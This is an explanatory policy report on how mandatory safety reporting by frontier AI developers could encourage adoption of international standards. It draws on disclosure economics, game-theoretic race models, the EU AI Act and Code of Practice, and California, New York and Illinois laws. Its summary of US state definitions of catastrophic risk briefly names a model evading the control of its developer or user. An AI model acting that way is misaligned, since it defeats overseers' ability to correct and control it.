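# International Reporting Regimes for AI: How Mandatory Disclosure Can Encourage Adoption of Agreed Safety Standards

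## What a reporting regime is and which standards it could promote

An international reporting regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules under which the companies that build the most capable AI models report on their safety practices to public authorities, and governments share some of what they learn with each other. The rules may require companies to report without requiring them to change what they do. Supporters still expect reporting to lead companies to adopt international standards, which are statements of required or recommended safety practice that several states or an international body have agreed on. Adopting a standard here means following it in practice, not just endorsing it or filing long reports about it. Aviation, health care and finance had reporting systems long before AI developers did, and much of the case for AI reporting rests on analogies with them.

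The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they use in training. They know far more about their models than any government does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that policymakers have little access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks, or about which safeguards work. Outside researchers cannot easily fill this gap, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out independent replication, and because the leading companies keep internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Competition also weakens the incentive to be careful, since a developer that delays a release for more testing may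 lose customers to a less cautious rival.

Most of these companies are in the United States and China. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders, and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the other frontier developers. Nearly every other state therefore faces risks from models built under another state's law.

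No international body can order these companies to follow a safety standard. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which reported in July 2026, has 40 experts who assess evidence but cannot set or enforce rules (The Next Web, 2026). On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), but his appeal is not binding. Reporting is attractive partly because states can accept it without handing control of their companies to anyone else. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observe that consensus becomes harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and they place self-reporting among the least intrusive methods.

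### The parts of a reporting regime

Anyone designing a reporting regime has to decide who reports, what the report contains, who receives it, when it is due, how much of it the public sees, and what happens after a report is submitted or missed.

For example, developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They submit a Model Report, which describes the model in depth. According to the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a developer submits the report by the time the model goes on the market, revises it within five days of a confirmed update to the model, and, with some exceptions, renews it at least every six months while the model is among the developer's most capable ones on sale.

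What is reported and who receives it have to be decided together, because some information is safe with a ministry but harmful in the hands of a competitor. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the idea for frontier AI, proposes that details of training runs, such as the model's architecture, data and computing power, go only to governments. Test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and accounts of incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) would also go to independent experts and other developers. A developer would have to share information to receive it, so that no company could benefit from its rivals' disclosures without making its own. Kolt and colleagues concede that the line between the categories is blurred, since a new technique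 for making a model follow instructions is a safety measure but may also make the model a better product.

They leave the timing open. A deadline counted in days before or after a release is easy to apply, but a model may be dangerous while the company is still using it only internally. A deadline tied to a level of capability would fit the risk better, though that level is harder to define.

Reports can also differ in whether they describe what a developer plans to do or what it has done. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document on how they will assess and manage severe risks from their models, but a regulator cannot tell from the framework whether staff followed it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries in five tiers. It places countries in the top tier only if they have reporting on implementation, guidance and supervision as well as disclosure,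 and places those with only a disclosure requirement in the fourth.

A reporting regime can impose no penalties or heavy fines, as long as the fines are for missing or false reports. Once an authority can punish or forbid the underlying practice, it is regulating safety directly. Licensing is the clearest example, because the developer needs permission before it acts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages this kind of advance approval for large training runs. Under the frontier AI laws of California and New York, by contrast, developers must disclose what their models can do, but regulators cannot halt a deployment, as Just Security points out.

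Reporting is easy to confuse with certification, auditing and treaty verification. In certification, a qualified body checks a company against a published standard, such as the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and issues a certificate that the company can show its customers. In an audit, someone checks whether claims are true, for instance by comparing a developer's published test results with its internal records. Treaty verification takes place between states. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites to check that governments are keeping their promises about nuclear material. A reporting regime can use any of these, and may need to if nobody believes the reports, but it can also exist without them.

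### Two layers

An international regime would have a national layer and an international one. In the national layer, developers report to an authority in a country where they are based or do business. That authority can compel them to report because it can use the courts and restrict access to its market. In the international layer, states report to one another or to an international body on their companies' practices or on their own supervision of them. Older organisations mostly work this way. Ho and colleagues point to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. All three examine whether governments have adopted good regulations, and in some cases whether governments enforce them, but leave national authorities to supervise the airlines, shipowners and banks.

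International reporting can reveal what no single authority would see. Suppose a developer splits a very large training run between data centres in two countries, so that each part stays below the size at which local law requires a report. Neither government would notice until they compared records. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford cited detecting such evasion as a reason for an international reporting regime at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). Trager proposed that companies that rent out computing power report alongside developers, but pass on only metadata where possible because their customers would object to exposure. Trager also accepted that states might need exemptions for national security, which is a large concession because many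 governments now treat advanced AI as a strategic asset.

Only fragments of the international layer exist. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine states, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris, together with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents between companies and governments, among governments, and among companies. They also see value in exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, but do not promise to create one. Neither the United States nor China signed.

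### Informing governments and changing conduct

Kolt and colleagues give three goals for reporting. The first is to raise awareness of risk by helping developers, governments and independent experts learn how and when AI systems fail. The second is to improve industry practice, since reporting would give developers an incentive to manage risks more carefully. The third is regulatory visibility, so that policymakers know enough about the technology to decide what to regulate and can respond to dangers that only governments are equipped to handle, such as a model's usefulness in building biological weapons.

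Better industry practice is the goal that matters for the adoption of standards, because it is about changing what developers do, whereas awareness and visibility are about informing people. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to learn from each other's reports and revise their own safety frameworks. They also expect that a duty to report test results could discourage a company from putting speed ahead of safety, and that scrutiny by outsiders would push less cautious companies towards the practices of the better ones. They support these predictions by comparison with older industries and do not measure any effect on AI developers. They also warn that a company that must disclose the results of its safety tests may decide to test less rigorously.

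A reporting regime can inform governments without changing developers' conduct. An official who wants early warning of a dangerous capability can work with a confidential report in whatever form the company prefers. For a regime to change conduct, someone with influence over the developer, such as a regulator, customer, insurer or investor, has to be able to see that the developer is falling short. A free-form description of safety practices makes this difficult, because a developer with poor practices can fulfil its duty by describing them accurately. A conformity report, in which the company states item by item whether it follows a named standard, is more useful for this purpose, but it is possible only if such a standard exists.

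### The candidate standards

There is no single agreed international standard for frontier AI safety, only a collection of texts that differ in subject, authorship and legal weight. According to UN News (2026), the UN's scientific panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines worldwide and found them fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested. Five texts are plausible candidates for a reporting regime to promote.

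ISO/IEC 42001 has the most settled text. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, published it in December 2023, and companies can be certified against it. It is a management-system standard, which means it requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its AI, keep records and improve its procedures over time. Because it applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, from a hospital to a frontier developer, it does not specify which dangerous capabilities a developer must test for or what level of risk is too high. A frontier developer could therefore conform fully and still release a model that most experts would consider unsafe.

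The Hiroshima code of conduct is closer to the subject. The G7 governments agreed it in October 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Its eleven actions include managing risks before and after release, securing models against theft and reporting publicly on systems' capabilities and limitations. The code is voluntary, its text is settled, and it already has a reporting system. The OECD series *Inside AI risk management* covers the second version of that system. The code's weakness as a benchmark is that it is general. Developers are meant to take "appropriate" measures, so two companies with very different practices could both say in good faith that they do.

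At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most extreme risks under control. The commitments address the risks at issue, but each company writes its own framework, and the frameworks differ considerably. In the comparison by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's framework covered biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, Nvidia scored its models on a five-step scale that also covered persuasion and unlawful discrimination, and xAI set its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues also found that the frameworks do not fully align with international risk-management standards. A report on the Seoul commitments could therefore show that a developer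 follows its own framework, but not that the framework is good. In China, 17 companies made separate pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024.

The EU Code of Practice is the most detailed text on frontier risks. For the most advanced models, it has numbered measures on evaluation, risk mitigation, information security and serious incidents, which a report could cite individually. Signing is voluntary, but the Code supports compliance with binding obligations in the AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list in Bengio et al. does not include Meta or any of the leading Chinese developers. The Code was also written around European law, and governments outside the EU had no vote on it.

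The European standards now in preparation will carry more formal authority, though for a different purpose. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request. They cover "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category defined by use in fields such as hiring or education, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Because work has been slow, the two bodies may skip the final vote on a standard if the preceding consultation goes well, a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. One major standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has been published, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists it as in force from 14 October 2026. The standard on risk management, which matters more for safety, was still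 a consultation draft in May, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Following one of these standards gives a company a legal presumption of compliance with the Act only after the Commission has reviewed the text and published a reference to it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) found no globally accepted standard for what counts as an AI incident or how to record one. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a common risk classification, citing the international scale for nuclear events as a precedent. New safety commitments also continue to appear. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles"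 in early December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles III. The Paris signatories committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards.

Until governments finish that work, a reporting regime would have to use one of the existing texts. The safety chapter of the EU Code is the strongest choice on content, because it is the only one of the five that both covers frontier risks and sets out measures specific enough to check one by one. It is unclear whether the US and Chinese governments would let their companies report against a European document.

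## Why a duty to disclose might lead developers to adopt a standard

Since a duty to disclose does not oblige a developer to change its conduct, anyone who expects the duty to spread a safety standard has to explain why a company would do more than the law asks. The usual explanation is that disclosure makes it expensive to ignore the standard. It rests on five premises:

1. Outsiders cannot now see which developers follow the standard.
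2. Reports would let them see it.
3. Some of the people who learn what the reports contain care whether developers follow the standard, and can act on what they learn.
4. Their reaction would cost a developer more than adopting the standard.
5. Lying in the report would also cost more than adopting.

If all five premises are true, a developer that cares only about its profits will adopt the standard. The argument's main attraction is that it does not rely on goodwill, but it fails if any premise is false. For example, if the reaction is too mild, developers will keep ignoring the standard and truthfully report that they do. If lying has too little consequence, they will falsely claim to follow it.

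### Why developers do not volunteer the information

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI through law, describes developers' practices as often highly opaque. Yet developers already publish safety frameworks, as well as model cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and limitations. A developer that follows a respected standard has good reason to tell its customers, who will then wonder whether companies that say nothing follow it too. If customers correctly infer that those companies don't, outsiders can already tell who follows the standard, and a legal duty to disclose would add only paperwork.

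Economists have a formal version of this objection, the unravelling result, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. The seller may say less than he knows but may not lie. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst, the seller does best to state the true number.

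*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, explains that when there are several sellers, disclosure starts with the best one. Suppose three developers would score 100, 50 and 30 on an assessment against a safety standard, and customers pay each developer according to the score they think it has. If all three are silent, customers assume each has the average score of 60, so the developer with 100 discloses. Customers then assume the other two have 40 each, so the one with 50 also discloses, and customers can infer that the last has 30. On this account, a law against lying is useful, but a law requiring disclosure achieves nothing because customers can already work out every score.

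The result depends on Grossman's strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers can check it for free, and that they know the seller has the information. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, only firms above some threshold of quality disclose, and the threshold rises with the cost, as Richarson (2001) recounts in *Discretionary Disclosure*. If disclosure costs 25 in the example, the developer with 100 still gains by disclosing. The developer with 50 would be left with 25, less than the 30 it would get even if customers took it for the worst of the three. It therefore stays silent, and customers cannot tell it from the developer with 30. If disclosure costs 65, none of the three discloses.

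For a frontier developer, the salaries of the people who write the report probably matter less than the harm its contents could do. A detailed account of safeguards may show rivals how a model works or help attackers bypass its protections, and an admission of weakness may later be used in a lawsuit. Richarson also mentions Verrecchia's later result that the disclosure threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more harm. By analogy, a developer should find it easier to get away with silence about a standard that asks only for "appropriate" measures than about one with numbered requirements.

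Developers can also benefit from staying silent when disclosure is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would be of no use to competitors. One answer is that outsiders do not know whether the managers have any information to withhold. Suppose half of all developers have never assessed themselves against the standard, and customers assume they would score 60, the average. The other half know their own scores, which are equally likely to be 100, 50 or 30. Those with 100 disclose and the rest say nothing. Customers cannot tell whether a silent developer has a bad score or no score, so they should expect a score of 52. A developer with a score of 50 therefore looks better by staying silent than by disclosing. The same can happen with a test for dangerous capabilities, because outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that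 ran the test and disliked the result from one that never ran it.

Unravelling also needs an attentive audience. Restaurants usually did not display their hygiene ratings until regulation required it, according to Dranove and Jin, and most patients do not know that hospital report cards exist. Sometimes all the companies in an industry prefer to stay silent. Cigarette makers were reluctant to discuss the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because doing so would have put customers off cigarettes altogether. AI developers could have a similar reason to avoid detailed comparisons of how dangerous their models are.

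These failures are the case for a mandate. A developer that must file a conformity report cannot save the cost of disclosure by staying silent, and if the form has a line for each measure, readers can see where a developer answered "not tested" and compare its answers with those of others. But disclosure still has a cost, and Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that if cost is the only reason for silence, compulsory disclosure is wasteful, because society spends more on it than the information is worth. That conclusion is less worrying for frontier AI than for ordinary products. A buyer who gets a poor washing machine bears most of the loss, whereas a severe AI accident would harm people who never bought anything from the developer, so the information is worth more to society than the developer gains by disclosing it.

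A mandate may also discourage developers from looking for risks, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. Dranove and Jin trace the point to economic models from 1985 and 1994, and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the findings. The remedy is to have developers report against a standard that requires tests for these risks. A skipped test then appears in the report as a departure from the standard, although a developer can still run a required test half-heartedly.

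### What the reports would show

An accurate report can still mislead by leaving out unfavourable results. In Milgrom (2008), *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a salesman has a chart showing the low lifetime cost of one furnace, and a careful buyer will wonder about the charts he did not bring. AI developers have much more to choose from, since they can run hundreds of tests and describe the flattering ones. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses this selective disclosure together with "safetywashing", in which a company looks safe because it discloses information or meets formal metrics that do little for actual safety. It proposes making the model card consistent with the developer's usage policy and licence, so that selective disclosure is harder to sustain, and adding outside checks such as audits.

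A fixed list of items deals with selective reporting, because the standard sets the questions and the developer has to answer all of them. It does less about safetywashing and may make it worse. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which firms that must disclose one aspect of quality invest in that aspect and cut back on the others. A developer might spend heavily on the tests on the list and neglect a risk that the people who wrote the standard did not foresee.

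In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Because many safety practices are still new, and developers are better placed than regulators to improve them, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules over time. Conformity reports, however, are easiest to read when the standard is specific. These aims conflict only partly, since Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could be rules already. A standard could, for instance, be precise about whether the developer tested a model before release and who saw the results, but leave the choice of test open. Readers would then learn who follows the standard, which is all the argument for adoption requires, although whether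 following it makes a model safe depends on how good the standard is.

### Who would react

The possible audiences for a report differ in what they care about and how much they can do. Customers, the most obvious audience, may be among the weaker ones.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model's provider, however, may invest too little because it does not receive the full value its safety work creates for others. Better information alone would not fix this, because the provider would still not be paid for that value. Customers also care most about harm to themselves. A hospital will pay for a model that keeps patient records private,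 but it has little reason to pay more for one that is less useful to a stranger who wants to build a weapon. Large buyers have more influence, and governments could refuse to buy from developers that do not follow the standard.

Insurers and investors stand to lose money if a developer causes an accident, so they have reason to read the reports even when customers do not. An insurer can raise its premium or refuse cover, and an investor can sell shares or press the board. But both consider risk only up to a limit, because an insurer pays no more than the policy promises and shareholders lose no more than their shares are worth. A disaster that would cost society a hundred times the company's value therefore matters to them about as much as one that would only bankrupt the company.

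A regulator that cannot order developers to adopt a standard can still ask follow-up questions, propose more tests or recommend a stricter law. Kolt and colleagues say that to do this well, it needs the ability to keep secrets, technical competence, independence, and enough resources and legal authority. They expect governments to need significant time and talent to build these capacities, so in the first years many reports may go to officials who cannot do much with them.

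*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a race to develop a new AI capability, in which companies that skip safety work go faster and usually win. A regulator slows down any unsafe company it catches, and companies see how much effort it puts into detection before they decide how to behave. If disaster is likely enough, companies act safely without supervision, and if it is unlikely enough, they act unsafely despite supervision. Between these extremes, a regulator that is good at detection can move the whole industry from unsafe to safe conduct. This is only partly encouraging for a reporting regime, because reports could improve detection, but an authority that merely receives them cannot slow a company's development as the model's regulator can.

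A voluntary standard can acquire legal force through the courts. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that courts judge this by reasonable practice, not merely by what is common in the industry. A court could therefore weigh a voluntary text, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, against a company that never agreed to follow it. A conformity report would help the claimant by recording, in the developer's own words, that it knew of a measure and did not take it. But courts act only after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it, which is hard when many people use the same model. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the report as vague as the rules allow.

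Rival developers are the audience most likely to understand a report, and they may respond by speeding up their own work. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability in its AI system. The warning lets other people prepare defences, for example by patching software. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a competitor may infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead and bring forward its next training run. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose most from this, so they stay silent more often.

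Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Shortly afterwards OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access to cybersecurity tools, but the public record is not enough to establish that it was responding to Anthropic. In a clearer case, from mathematics, OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

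The model implies that a mandate could make a competitor speed up more often. When warnings are voluntary, the competitor knows that many advanced laboratories keep quiet, so it is cautious about inferring progress from the warnings it sees, and over a wide range of cases it speeds up only some of the time. If every dangerous finding had to be published, that reason for caution would disappear, and the competitor would speed up every time, provided that an average finding was a strong enough sign of progress. Rewarding voluntary reporting can also produce more warnings while making the competitor more likely to speed up after each one. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel with a narrower audience can sharply reduce the acceleration that follows each public warning. The problem is also smaller for conformity reports, because a statement that the developer has followed a testing procedure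 reveals little about its research progress, while the test results may reveal a lot.

Other states can react in ways that private companies cannot. A government that learns that foreign developers ignore the standard can restrict their access to its market or press their home government to act. It may also decide that holding back its own companies is too risky. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a contest between two economies with a formula in which each side's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of the other side's. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a state that does more of it becomes less secure, whatever the other state does, and both cut safety to the minimum. Under this formula, a government that receives a report that its rival is being careful has no reason to be careful too. But the formula leaves out direct losses from accidents, and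 its conclusion is much weaker for measures that barely slow development, such as telling other governments about serious incidents.

The last audience is the company's own management. Staff have to collect the answers before a report can go out, and an executive who has to sign it will want to know whether they are true. Senior managers may discover that a team skipped a test or that two departments each thought the other was responsible for security. Kolt and colleagues suggest that information from reporting could help developers set up internal audits and emergency plans. Reporting can have this effect even if only a ministry sees the report. But managers who already know that the company falls short, and have decided to accept the risk, learn nothing from it.

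### The developer's calculation

These reactions give a developer a financial reason to adopt the standard if their expected cost is higher than the cost of adopting it. Suppose that adopting the standard costs a developer 40 units of money, and that if outsiders find out it has not adopted, it loses 200 through lost customers, higher premiums and legal trouble. With no duty to report, there is a 10% chance that they will find out, perhaps from a leak or an accident. The expected cost of ignoring the standard is then 10% of 200, or 20. That is less than 40, so the developer does not adopt.

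Now suppose the law requires a truthful report and imposes a fine of 100 for a false one. A developer that admits it has not adopted loses 200 for certain. One that lies loses 300 if authorities detect the lie, 200 from the reaction and 100 from the fine. If authorities detect 20% of lies, the expected loss from lying is 60 and the developer does better to adopt. If they detect only 10%, the expected loss is 30 and the developer lies.

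| Choice | No duty, 10% chance of exposure | Duty, 20% of lies detected | Duty, 10% of lies detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the standard | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Do not adopt, and admit it | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Do not adopt, and hide it | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Cheapest choice | Do not adopt | Adopt | Lie |

In general, let C be the cost of adoption, L the loss when outsiders know that the developer has not adopted, F the fine for a false report and d the chance of detecting a lie. The developer adopts if C is less than both L and d × (L + F). With the figures above, detection has to exceed about 13%. If detection stays at 10%, the fine would have to rise above 200. Alternatively, if shared testing tools cut the cost of adoption from 40 to 25, the developer would adopt even with 10% detection and the original fine. The regime also needs a penalty for not filing a report, or the developer will choose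 not to file.

Under this condition, a fine for lying cannot make up for outsiders' indifference. If their reaction cost the developer only 30, it could admit that it ignores the standard and still come out ahead, because it would save the 40 that adoption costs. A higher fine would make its report more honest but would not change its conduct. The example assumes that outsiders react as strongly to an admission as to an exposure. In practice people tend to be more lenient with those who confess, which encourages honesty but weakens the incentive to adopt the standard.

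The example is arguably too simple, because companies rarely have to choose between the truth and a flat lie. They can describe weak testing as "risk-based" or count a partly finished measure as complete. Such shading is harder to detect and punish than a lie, so it lowers both d and F. Precise questions and a rule that makes named executives answerable for the report both help, but any standard for a technology that changes this fast will leave some room for interpretation. A company may also overestimate or underestimate the odds of detection. Since nobody knows the real values of the four quantities, the comparison is best used as a guide to which changes push developers towards adoption.

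### Two rivals

So far the cost of adoption has been a fixed number. In a race it depends on what the competitor does, because a safety measure that delays a release by a month is much less costly if the rival accepts the same delay. Suppose two developers each decide whether to adopt, with these payoffs:

| | Rival adopts | Rival holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | 3 | 0 |
| Developer holds out | 2.5 | 2 |

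Both developers prefer that both adopt, which gives each a payoff of 3. But a developer that adopts alone gets nothing, so each will refuse if it expects the other to refuse. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) lists the adoption of technical standards among the problems that people have used the game to represent. The game is stable both when everyone cooperates and when everyone refuses, and ending up with refusal is a coordination failure.

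Suppose a developer thinks its rival will adopt the standard with probability p. It gets 3p on average if it adopts and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) if it holds out. These are equal when p is 0.8, so adopting is better only if the developer thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to adopt. Two companies that would both like to adopt could easily lack that much confidence in each other.

Credible reports can make a developer more confident that its rival will adopt the standard. Suppose each developer starts out thinking that the other is 50% likely to adopt, and will itself adopt only if that estimate rises above 80%. Developers that adopt always report it, and one in four of those that hold out falsely reports the same. A report of adoption then raises the estimate to exactly 80%, so reports persuade the other developer only if fewer than one in four holdouts lie. Reports can therefore help even when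 some are false and no customer, court or regulator punishes anyone. They can also do harm, because a developer that was ready to adopt without knowing its rival's choice will hold out if the rival reports that it is holding out.

Timing also matters, because a yearly report describes what a rival did last year, and the rival can train and release a new model before the next one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in its survey of race models, mentions work by Fudenberg and Koh on how the speed of monitoring affects a two-firm research race. What developers learn about each other's progress may matter as much as what they learn about safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the opponent's behaviour and the player's position in the race both influenced how safely players developed. These patterns come from exploratory analyses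 that were not preregistered, and the race was short and stylised. If companies behave the same way, a report showing that a rival is developing safely may not change a developer's conduct when it also shows that the developer is behind.

If the payoff for holding out against an adopter rises from 2.5 to 4, because the company that skips the safety work can take the whole market, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Holding out is now better whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation between artificial agents, distinguishes the two games by motive. In a stag hunt, players refuse to cooperate out of fear that the other will not, while in a prisoner's dilemma they also act out of greed. Information can remove the fear but not the greed, because a developer that is certain its rival has adopted still gains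 by holding out.

Reports can still help if they lead someone to penalise a developer that holds out. A penalty of more than 1 makes it worthwhile to adopt when the rival does, which turns the situation back into a stag hunt. With a penalty of 1.5, for instance, a developer does better to adopt if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. A penalty of more than 2 makes adoption the better choice whatever the rival does. But the penalty has to reach both developers. If only one faces a penalty of 1.5, perhaps because the other's government does not enforce the standard, the unpenalised developer holds out. The first developer can foresee this, so it holds out too, because taking the penalty leaves it with 0.5 and adopting alone would leave it with nothing.

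## Who must report, and what, under current AI laws

Mandatory disclosure can influence only the developers it covers, and only if their reports contain information outsiders can use. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already require frontier developers to report on safety. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect the same day, but its main duties begin a year later.

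The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks from the United States and abroad, and found four obligations in all of them. Developers must write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models for severe risks and take steps to reduce those risks. CSIS found much less agreement on which models and companies to cover and how severe an outcome must be to count.

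### The European Union

The AI Act's safety duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that trains a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and deploys it in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026). An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers usually estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens in the training data (words or parts of words), and then by six. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The EU can also apply the duties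 to a smaller model by designating it as posing a systemic risk.

A developer that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice agrees to write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, along with the Model Reports described earlier and reports of serious incidents. The developer publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the regulator sees far more than the public does. Signatories also agree to have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release.

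The deadline for an incident report depends on the harm. According to Kodama and Chen, a signatory has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must give the root cause and the chain of events, which makes them much more useful to other developers than a notice that an incident occurred.

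OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company in this position compare its own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. A company may still accept this extra scrutiny to keep its freedom to choose its methods.

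Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, but Kodama and Chen gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement, so there has been little time to see how strict the Commission will be.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially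 contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its protection of model weights (the trained parameters) and its use of national and international standards. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one,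 so Kodama and Chen expect New York's frameworks to be more detailed.

The states leave the substance of the framework to the developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), pointed out that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. However, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. This gives public promises legal force, but it also encourages developers to be cautious in making them. A developer can break the law by skipping a test it promised to run before every release, so promising only "appropriate testing" is safer.

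A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and it can be part of an ordinary model card. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

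Smaller frontier developers have to publish much less. Their transparency reports must include their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. They do not have to disclose whether they tested the model for anything dangerous.

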